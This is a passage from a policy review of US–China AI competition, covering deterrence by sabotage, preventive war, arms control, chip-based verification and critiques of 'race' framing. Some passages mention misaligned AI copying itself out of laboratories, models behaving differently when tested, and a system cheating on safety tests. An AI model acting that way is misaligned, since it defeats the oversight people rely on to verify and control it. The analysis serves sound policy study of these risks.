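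David Abecassis set out the problem of the red line most fully in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk of losing control of AI. Each new model speeds up AI research a little more, so a country could approach fully automated research in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Developers themselves cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and later improvements can make a finished model more capable. A foreign government has to judge all this from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that the MAIM proposal underestimates how hard such observation would be.

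Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a government needs inspections to know when its threat applies.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot one down, and that uncertainty probably makes it more cautious.

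A vague red line can deter attacks on a power grid, since a country has no ordinary reason to attack one and can easily stay well away from the line. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), however, AI companies approach the line just by improving their products, and a government that wanted to keep a safe distance would have to give up some of the benefits of AI.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power, both of which are easier to observe than a model's abilities. His proposal resembles one from 2023 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of his institute, who wanted countries to agree on a moratorium and to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. An earlier line would leave more time to respond, but it would require governments to threaten war over equipment with many peaceful uses.

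### Would sabotage work?

Deterrence theorists distinguish between denial, which persuades an opponent that an action will fail, and punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the action succeeded. MAIM starts as a form of denial, so it depends heavily on how much damage sabotage can do.

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI development. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to an undamaged version. Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked machines in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two exercises where participants played the American and Chinese governments, each side often sabotaged the other, but Abecassis never saw the attacks stop AI development. He acknowledges that a few such exercises are weak evidence.

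Missiles would do more damage, but Mazarr and his colleagues doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also found that threatening to attack a country's project gives it little incentive to stop, because it would lose roughly as much by giving the project up as by being attacked. It may as well continue and hope the attack never comes. To change that calculation, the threat has to include further punishment, which raises the risk of a wider war.

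Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop a project. Powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years, and a country protecting itself would have to divert money and effort from research. A government that ignored every warning and request for inspection would also reveal a good deal about its intentions. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to delay a project and gain information, but it describes a long and hostile contest more than a stable balance.

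### Would a government take the risk?

Even a state that could do serious damage might decide not to attack. Firing missiles at another great power's companies would be an extraordinary response to training AI models, which is a normal commercial activity. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China would also have to consider the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

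Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments come to understand what superintelligence could do. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which is some sign that data centres have already become military targets. But Iran was already in conflict with the United States, and starting a war over a data centre is a much bigger step than attacking one during an existing conflict.

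A preventive attack is one meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, presents a framework for judging when AGI might provoke such an attack. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, the AI race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI might become could make them readier to attack, but not telling them would mean hoping that the machines bring stability by themselves.

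MAIM depends on leaders holding the dangerous belief that superintelligence matters, because a government that doubts this has no reason to threaten anyone over it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) apply to MAIM a Cold War worry that someone always fails to get the message. A government that did not understand the logic of MAIM might cross a red line without realizing it, or mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a general war.

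Researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive war is. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) put Burdette and his co-authors at the low end and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. Delaney's figures fall in between. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These figures are personal judgments, but they help show that MAIM can fail at any of three points. They cover only whether the MAIM dynamic would appear, and Delaney treats whether it would last for years or decades as a separate question.

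### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Most of the danger in this debate would arise only if superintelligence could make one country dominant. James Fearon, in an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that it could give one nuclear power dominance over another. To disarm a rival, a country would have to destroy or block practically every weapon the rival could launch. It could never fully test its plan, and a single failure could cost it several cities. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random, cut its command systems off from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its warheads. Fearon concludes that even a country with an enormous lead in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

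If he is right, a nuclear power would lose much less from being dominated than Hendrycks and his co-authors assume. In the worked example, lowering that loss from 100 to 40 raised the threshold for a strike from 20 per cent to 50. Fearon is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups to build weapons of mass destruction or to undermine a society from within. MAIM would do little about those dangers, although the nonproliferation part of the strategy addresses them directly.

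Fearon's argument seems stronger than the case against it, because an attacker needs near-perfect success and a defender needs only a few surviving missiles. It is less reassuring as a forecast of what governments will do, since leaders act on what they believe about a technology, as Mueller stresses in the same collection. Rendall and colleagues warn that groundless fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. Fearon's reasoning can prevent a war only if the leaders of the weaker side accept it.

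### Reassuring rivals instead

Patell and Guest explore whether the leading country could calm those fears itself. They assume that the leader is the United States, and they define "trampling" as using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. Under their strategy of restraint, the United States would credibly commit not to trample its rivals even if it became able to. They think this would serve American interests too, because a war with China would be very costly for Americans. Washington sometimes made a similar choice during the Cold War, when it designed nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning.

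Such a promise may not bind a government that later gains overwhelming power, because the penalties for breaking it could look trivial by then. The government's intentions may also change as new leaders take office or as domination starts to look achievable. Public promises are therefore weak by themselves. Patell and Guest suggest adding measures that would make trampling harder, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into AI models' instructions or changing the rules on who in government may use the most powerful systems. They also discuss stronger guarantees, but some of those depend on technology that does not yet exist.

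Restraint looks more feasible when rivals are uncertain. Suppose China puts the chance that decisive advantages are possible at 60 per cent, the chance that the United States would get one at 60 per cent, and the chance that it would then trample China at 60 per cent. The combined chance is about 22 per cent, just above the 20 per cent threshold in the worked example. Lowering the chance of trampling to 50 per cent brings the combined chance to 18 per cent, so a little reassurance is enough. But if China were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, Washington would have to get the chance of trampling below 20 per cent. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not be enough if China were also sure of American hostility.

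American policy has not made a balance of power easier to reach. Jake Sullivan's goal of an unlimited lead in chips gave China no reason to expect the United States to stop at a lead China could consider safe.

Mazarr would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each disperses and hardens its data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for an AI industry resilient enough to discourage attack. Mazarr is confident partly because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so that no single moment offers total victory. A rapid intelligence recursion would undermine this expectation.

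His advice contradicts MAIM, which requires data centres to remain vulnerable. An underground data centre could protect ordinary research from sabotage, or it could shelter a bid for dominance until it was too late to stop. Rivals could not easily tell which, and that difficulty is one of the two conditions that Jervis thought made the security dilemma severe.

### Deterrence and misaligned AI

MAIM could help with alignment by slowing development, which would give researchers more time to learn how to make AI systems controllable. It could also steer developers away from intelligence recursion, in which people would have the least oversight of what they were building. The proposed red line would then protect against loss of control as well as foreign domination, which is an advantage over a policy concerned only with who wins.

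But deterrence does not make any AI system safe. For Delaney, the value of a joint slowdown depends on whether researchers solve alignment in the time it provides, and sabotage does not help them do that. Governments might instead spend the time hiding and defending their projects. A system on the permitted side of the red line could still have goals nobody intended, and bombing the data centre where it was trained would not stop it if it had already copied itself elsewhere. A rival that tampered with training could also leave the developers with a model whose faults they did not understand.

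A long period of deterrence might even increase the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that each country would want AI systems that strongly favoured its own side and policed its rivals, and that this could encourage power-seeking. This is speculative, since it depends on the systems' training. They also expect a deterrence regime to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what AI projects need. If a dangerous project eventually fits into a small data centre, rivals may be unable to find or stop it.

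MAIM also makes it hard to decide how secure laboratories should be. Delaney advises its supporters against giving laboratories the highest level of protection from hackers, so that foreign governments can monitor and easily disrupt their work. But the strategy's nonproliferation part requires laboratories to keep their models away from terrorists and criminals. A laboratory would need defences strong enough to stop a criminal group but weak enough to admit a foreign intelligence service, and AI that makes criminals better hackers would narrow the gap between the two. Some defences against model theft would also help stop a misaligned model from copying itself out of the laboratory.

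## The case for mutual restraint and arms control

Other writers start from the same rivalry and fear as the supporters of MAIM but conclude that the United States and China should agree to hold back. They argue that each country has selfish reasons to avoid a race, though they do not expect the two to trust each other.

### Kissinger, Allison and Ferguson

Henry Kissinger made this argument in the last year of his life with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist known for his work on the Cuban missile crisis. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) pointed out that Washington and Moscow had found common interests even while racing to build weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people. Neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Each would also be in danger if terrorists stole a weapon from the other, so they told each other how they guarded their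 arsenals. While both were still seeking superiority, they agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and they stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere.

Kissinger and Allison thought only the United States and China could train the most advanced AI models, which gave the two countries a brief chance to set limits before others caught up. They dismissed a pause in AI development and a global AI authority because both would require leading states to yield sovereignty. In their view, no great power had ever given up a new technology that it feared a rival might use against it. They proposed private talks between Presidents Biden and Xi, an advisory group of scientists from both countries, an American commission to draft mandatory safeguards, and eventually an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The presidents agreed that November to hold talks, but only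 one meeting took place, in Geneva.

Allison treated arms control as compatible with competition. Rendall and colleagues quote him calling AI the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen" and saying that the United States can win. In *National Insecurity of AI*, Allison (2024) also recommended the history of nuclear arms control as a guide.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian and Kissinger biographer Niall Ferguson (2026) argues that China should want limits on AI now because it is behind. The Soviet Union refused to discuss arms limits until it had caught up, but Ferguson thinks China is too exposed to wait. Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and he expected China to have no equivalent for at least six months. He feared that Xi might respond by taking control of the Taiwan Strait, and with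 it the factories that make nearly all of the most advanced chips. He thinks the United States also has reasons for restraint, because it spends more on debt interest than on defence and has used up much of its stock of some weapons in the war with Iran. He proposes that the two countries use their joint lead to stop models as powerful as Mythos from spreading.

In June, Ferguson saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement. The dialogue that the two governments set up in September commits them only to "exchange views", according to official texts quoted by ChinaTechNews. Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel provides for limits or inspections. China's willingness to talk fits Ferguson's argument, but his Soviet precedent may count against it. The Soviet Union was also exposed to a stronger rival in the late 1940s, and it rejected limits that it thought would keep it behind.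 China could reject limits for the same reason.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. One is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

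An American project to build superintelligence could start a war, because rivals would see it as a threat to their survival. Foreign spies could erase the American lead by stealing the results, and if they were unable to, their governments would have more reason to attack. Rivals might not attack if they didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no need to race them. The project would be hard to hide because the data centres would be too large. Rivals might also hold back if they expected to win, but the race would then be so close that nobody had time for safety.

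The race could also end in loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is in general, but they argue that it becomes more likely and more harmful if superintelligence is as powerful as the racers assume. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. A decisive advantage would probably require a sudden leap in ability, because rivals would catch up or intervene if progress were gradual, and a sudden leap would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of their government.

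This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who makes both assumptions. It has less force against someone who wants only a general lead in technology, and Katzke and Futerman accept that such a lead need not involve a race to superintelligence. They also do not show that a state should hold back alone. In one of their examples, the American government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If Chinese domination would be as bad as losing control, a government concerned only with its own survival should build it. An agreement would change that only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

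Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that superintelligence would be decisive. They warn that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of AI. They also find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and then impose safety rules. The plan seems to assume that China would not attack before the United States won, and that Washington could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that Washington would care enough about safety to use its lead to impose such rules, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

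### How sure each side would have to be

The prisoner's dilemma described earlier can include the risk of losing control. In that game, a state got 5 for racing alone, 4 if both sides held back, 2 if both raced, and 0 if it held back while its rival raced. If any race carries a 25 per cent chance of losing control, and that outcome is worth 0 to everyone, the same as being dominated, then racing alone is worth three-quarters of 5, or 3.75, and mutual racing is worth 1.5. Mutual restraint is still worth 4, so a state that is certain of its rival's restraint now prefers to hold back, which makes this an assurance game instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

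The state still has to be very confident that its rival will hold back. If *p* is the probability that the rival does so, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3.75*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*). Restraint is better only when *p* is above about 86 per cent.

| Chance of losing control in a race | Payoff for racing alone | Payoff if both race | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
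| 10% | 4.5 | 1.8 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 25% | 3.75 | 1.5 | 86% |
| 40% | 3 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1 | 40% |

Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect, but this depends on the payoffs they chose. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing alone is worth 2, and racing when its rival also races is worth 1. With those payoffs, a state needs to be only about 11 per cent sure that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice.

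The case for restraint is stronger if leaders think losing control of AI would be worse than foreign domination. Realists have some reason to think so, since human extinction would destroy every state. If losing control is valued at −4 instead of 0, and harms the restrained state as much as the one that raced, the confidence needed at a 25 per cent risk falls from 86 per cent to 55 per cent. But a government that puts the risk at only a few per cent would race with either value. Better evidence about the danger might change that, but inspections cannot.

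### What nuclear history can and cannot teach

Much of the thinking about AI agreements draws on nuclear history. The 43 works in Hatz's review fall into four problem areas. Some study how scientists and governments first tried to control atomic energy. Others apply nuclear strategy to competition between states, look for models for international institutions and agreements, or draw lessons from nuclear power stations for domestic safety rules.

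Hatz identifies several uses for the nuclear comparison. It supplies concepts such as deterrence and stability. It makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once considered putting atomic energy under international control. It also provides warnings, such as one from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. He concluded that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build powerful systems, because rivals would be close behind. This is a problem for any plan that relies on having a long lead in which to work on safety.

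AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons. It has uses throughout the economy rather than a single purpose, and private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments built the first bombs. Experts also still disagree about the dangers of AI, while Hiroshima left little doubt about what nuclear weapons could do. Many of the works discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most of those express doubt that governments could simply copy the agency. And because there is only one nuclear history, nobody can tell how much of the long peace came from good policy and how much from luck.

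The review covers only works written to draw lessons from nuclear history, so it can show how scholars have used that comparison but not whether another, such as aviation or biotechnology, would have been more useful.

### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The most ambitious attempt at nuclear control failed within months. In 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, proposed an international authority that alone would own dangerous nuclear materials and plants. The United States would share its secrets and give up its weapons, and no country could build its own. President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of the plan to the United Nations. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, rejected it, and three years later the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

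Under Baruch's version, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted those bombs destroyed first. Hatz cites a RAND study in which Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Other researchers in her review also blame secrecy, domestic politics and concerns about sovereignty for the plan's failure.

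The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much easier for the superpowers to accept because they could keep their weapons. Countries without the bomb promised not to build it and received help with civilian nuclear power. Kissinger and Allison count 186 countries that have made this promise and only nine that have nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Realists would expect powerful states to prefer a treaty that preserves their position to one that takes it away.

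An agreement to limit the most capable American and Chinese AI systems would share the Baruch Plan's weakness if it froze the competition while the United States was ahead. An agreement to keep dangerous models from terrorists and smaller states would be closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That may be why American officials began in 2026 with misuse by non-state actors. But such an agreement would do little to prevent an American or Chinese laboratory from losing control of an AI system.

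American chip controls complicate even this easier bargain. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* questions whether Washington can persuade Beijing to help build a non-proliferation system while enforcing controls aimed specifically at China. This would be like asking a country to co-sponsor a nuclear non-proliferation treaty while denying it uranium.

### What inspectors could check

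Kissinger and Allison observe that nuclear limits emerged where each side could see what the other was doing. Inspectors cannot count ideas the way they count missiles. The parts of AI that are easiest to measure are its chips, data centres and the electricity they use.

| What inspectors want to know | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips a country has | Records from the few factories that make them | Smuggled, stockpiled and older chips |
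| Where the largest AI projects are | Satellite images and electricity use | Small or scattered sites |
| How much computing a training run used | Records from the chips themselves | Chips that keep no trustworthy record |
| Which algorithms developers have discovered | Whistleblowers and spies | Ideas leave few physical traces |
| Whether a model is aligned | Test results | A model may behave differently in tests |

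Hatz reports that Mauricio Baker, a specialist in nuclear verification, thinks verifying AI agreements may be manageable if inspectors focus on hardware and governments prepare the methods in advance. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Nuclear history also has no equivalent to the release of a trained model, which anyone can then copy.

Inspections must also reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that they endanger it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this trade-off the main reason arms control is rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later argued that the problem is smallest when military and civilian versions of a technology look different and the technology is not widespread in society. Katzke and Futerman, who use this later work, admit that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a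 superintelligence project would still stand out because it would need the very largest data centres. This seems too optimistic, since companies sell access to their most capable models and a superintelligence project could look much like work on the next commercial product.

Better hardware might let a country prove more about its AI work while revealing less of it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes sealing a small extra processor inside a tamper-resistant case with each AI chip. This guarantee processor would record what the chip did and sign statements about it. A developer could then prove that a training run stayed below an agreed size, or that a model had passed certain tests, without handing over the model or its data. A stricter version would block forbidden work, such as an unauthorised large training run.

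Signed records could also make the new incident channel more useful. If a government reported that one of its AI systems had tried to cheat on its safety tests, a rival might suspect the report was a trick to make it slow down. Aarne and Petrie point out that a verifiable record would make the warning more convincing.

Rivals would first have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the American National Security Agency secretly weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that each bloc could make its own guarantee processor, with the chip shutting down if their outputs differed. Inspectors could also take apart one device in every thousand at random. They would then have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and a 95 per cent chance if there were 3,000. But a spy might need only one compromised device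 to steal a finished model, and random checks would almost certainly miss it.

The device also could not show whether a model was aligned. It could prove that the model had passed a test, but leading models can often tell when they are being tested. Aarne and Petrie hope that researchers will find better tests for deception, or ways to detect it inside the model. Until then, the parties to an agreement could verify that developers had taken certain precautions, but not that the precautions had worked.

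### When algorithms improve

Limits on hardware weaken as developers learn to do more with the same chips. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later.

The table shows what this could mean for inspectors if a training run lasts 90 days and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 can do.

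| Years from now | Operations needed for the same model | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

A site with 32,000 advanced chips uses enough electricity to attract attention, but 150 chips would fit in a server room. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the number of chips needed would take about five years to fall that far, instead of three.

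Recent experience suggests this is already a serious problem. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. By his account, Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. In 2023 the Biden administration had required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A treaty with the same threshold would not have covered those models. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, which suggests that outsiders would struggle to judge compliance without access to a company's records.

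Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but to keep up with sixfold gains they would have to cut it by five-sixths every year, and the limit would soon cover a great deal of ordinary research and business. Aarne and Petrie think governments could adjust technical thresholds over time, but they accept that algorithmic progress could eventually make even small training runs dangerous.

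Limiting the total computing power available for AI research might work better than limiting the size of each training run. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for that research, so a limit on the total might slow the discovery of better algorithms. Existing algorithms would still be available, however. Hardware limits therefore seem to offer a delay of a few years, and Rendall and colleagues also expect widely available hardware to be enough for superintelligence in the long run.

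### Cheating, breakout and trust

Sceptics doubt that governments would keep such an agreement even if inspectors knew what to look for. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) summarises their argument that a general-purpose technology developed by civilians will be exceptionally hard to control. longwalls, in *artificial intelligence arms control*, argues that countries will need their own cutting-edge AI to be great powers, which gives them a strong reason to cheat.

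One reply is that agreements can be useful even when somebody breaks them. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale, but *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that the ban still reduced the weapons' importance. Hardly any government will admit to having them, and scientists cannot openly work on them. This is a fair point about biological weapons but less reassuring about AI. The United States could still rely on its nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union cheated, whereas if superintelligence gave a cheater a decisive strategic advantage, its rival would have nothing to fall back on.

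Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when a state would gain by cheating on an agreement. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. Once inspectors catch a cheater, both sides race. If victory is worth *W*, the race carries a risk *r* of catastrophe, and the state that cheated first has a probability *q* of winning, cheating is worth *W*(1 − *r*)*q*. The agreement is stable as long as this is less than 1. With *W* at 1.5 and *r* at 10 per cent, a state gains by cheating only if *q* is above 74 per cent. They think inspectors could probably catch a cheater before it had an advantage that large.

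If victory is worth 2, however, the threshold falls to 56 per cent. A cheater caught immediately would still have about a 50 per cent chance of winning, so inspectors would have little time to detect cheating. If victory is worth 3, the threshold is 37 per cent and no inspection system could make the agreement stable. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that *W*, the value of victory, could be anywhere from 2 to 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. Defensive realism implies a *W* near 1. Offensive realism implies a much higher *W*, so it predicts the agreement would fail.

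Breakout, the sudden abandonment of an agreement, would also be dangerous. If an agreement relied on inspections alone, each country would still have many chips that it could switch to forbidden work overnight. Chips that blocked forbidden work would prevent this, but a country that found a way around the restrictions could pull far ahead while its rivals' chips remained restricted. Governments would have to choose between an agreement that could collapse quickly and one that could give a successful cheater a larger lead.

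The recent record of arms control does not inspire much trust. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish research institute FIIA, notes that the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, and withdrew from the treaty banning nuclear tests. FIIA still thinks that the reasoning behind such agreements could make the AI race safer. The missile treaty lasted more than thirty years, and an AI agreement might need to last only until researchers make real progress on alignment, though nobody knows how long that would take.

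### Sharing safety research

Rendall and colleagues think cooperation on safety research might succeed even if efforts to limit AI fail. No government benefits when a rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods of preventing it. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government could share alignment research without inspections or a treaty, and this might persuade its rivals that it did not want a race. Shared research could also reduce the risk from reckless developers elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build AGI in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. As a first step, they suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums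 on AI safety.

This proposal requires much less trust than a limit on AI, but it still requires some. Hatz describes a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, in which Jeffrey Ding found that more complex safety technologies required close technical work that risked exposing sensitive information. Alignment methods may also require such work, because they can depend on how a developer trains its models. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably would also make it more useful to an army, so a government worried about relative gains might keep its best methods to itself. A rival that received them might not use them if they slowed it down.

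## The case that the race is misdescribed

Advocates of primacy, deterrence and arms control disagree about how the United States should handle its contest with China over AI, but most accept that it is, or could easily become, a race. Critics question that description. Some think AI is the wrong kind of thing to have an arms race over. Others worry that talk of a race could start one, or suspect that companies spread the story because they profit from it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because people's motives for describing a race don't determine whether there is one.

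### A technology, not a weapon

Heather Roff, an American scholar of military AI, wrote in 2019 that the arms race frame "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre (2021) quotes her in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* and argues that AI is less like a missile than like electricity, which has uses in almost every industry. Countries may well be competing to adopt AI, but most of what they stand to gain has nothing to do with weapons.

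Scharre tests the term "arms race" against a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved it for roughly comparable powers whose rivalry makes their military spending grow abnormally fast. Military budgets normally grew by 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grew by more than 10 per cent and sometimes by 20 or 25. The United States and China are arguably comparable enough, but the Pentagon spent only about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. Raising the growth of its whole budget from 5 per cent to 10 through AI alone would have required another $35 billion in a single year. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share of the budget at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition" among armed forces to learn to use the technology.

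Wallace's test may miss a cheap technology that could transform warfare without much effect on total budgets. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a narrower figure, the Pentagon's request for AI money, which rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 per cent a year. Civilian and military AI have also become harder to separate since Scharre wrote. Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a Pentagon system that used Anthropic's Claude, which is also an ordinary commercial product, helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours.

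Scharre prefers to call military competition a security dilemma, but he still considers it dangerous. He worries most about speed and skipped testing. If one side's machines make decisions faster, the other may have to automate as well, until neither side's commanders can restrain their own forces. High-speed trading has caused sudden market crashes in a similar way. Financial regulators can halt trading, but under international anarchy no equivalent authority can halt a war.

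His example of skipped testing is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. The case shows that armed forces will cut corners under pressure, and that the pressure need not come from a race.

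In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues more broadly that the country that spreads general-purpose technologies most widely gains the most from them. Strategists often assume instead that the country that invents and dominates the newest industries will lead the world. In his account, general-purpose technologies take decades to raise productivity because companies have to reorganise and workers have to learn new skills. In the late nineteenth century Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy by training many mechanical engineers and using better machinery across its factories. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, partly because American businesses made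 wider use of computers.

If AI follows this pattern, having the best model for a few months matters much less than having engineers, technical standards and ordinary businesses that can put good models to use.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that a lead in AI is hard to keep. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced lithography have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. They conclude that AI competition has no finish line, and that a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability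 to do AI research or threatening it into submission. They think officials who want that should tell the public.

These arguments are persuasive against the phrase "arms race", but weaker against the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Ding's examples are technologies that people had to install and learn to use. AI that could do much of the research and installation might spread through an economy in years instead of decades. Arbel and Tokson admit that self-improving AI could create a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns, partly because of scaling laws, which describe how performance rises with computing power. Those laws give little information about the returns from better algorithms, which automated researchers would also seek. Aschenbrenner's case for a lead depends on such automated research, so it does not require AI to be a weapon.

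Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good for the countries involved, even if they are selfish. Her criticism applies even if the race has a finish line. Katzke and Futerman reached much the same conclusion by assuming that superintelligence would be decisive.

### Talk that could start a race

Constructivists are international relations scholars who think that states' ideas about each other shape how they behave under anarchy. Alexander Wendt observed in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. The number of weapons doesn't explain this difference. Americans regard Britain as a friend, and years of dealings between the two countries have confirmed it. On this view, the way American leaders talk about Chinese AI helps determine how dangerous it seems to Americans and how dangerous American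 AI seems to Beijing.

Securitisation theory describes how such talk leads to policy. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority declares a threat to the survival of something people value. The attempt succeeds only if the audience agrees, and it then accepts measures it would normally reject, such as secrecy or the suspension of ordinary rules. The theory is about who declares threats and what they can do as a result, and it leaves open whether the threats are real. Wæver generally preferred to deal with problems through ordinary politics, in which people can weigh benefits against drawbacks.

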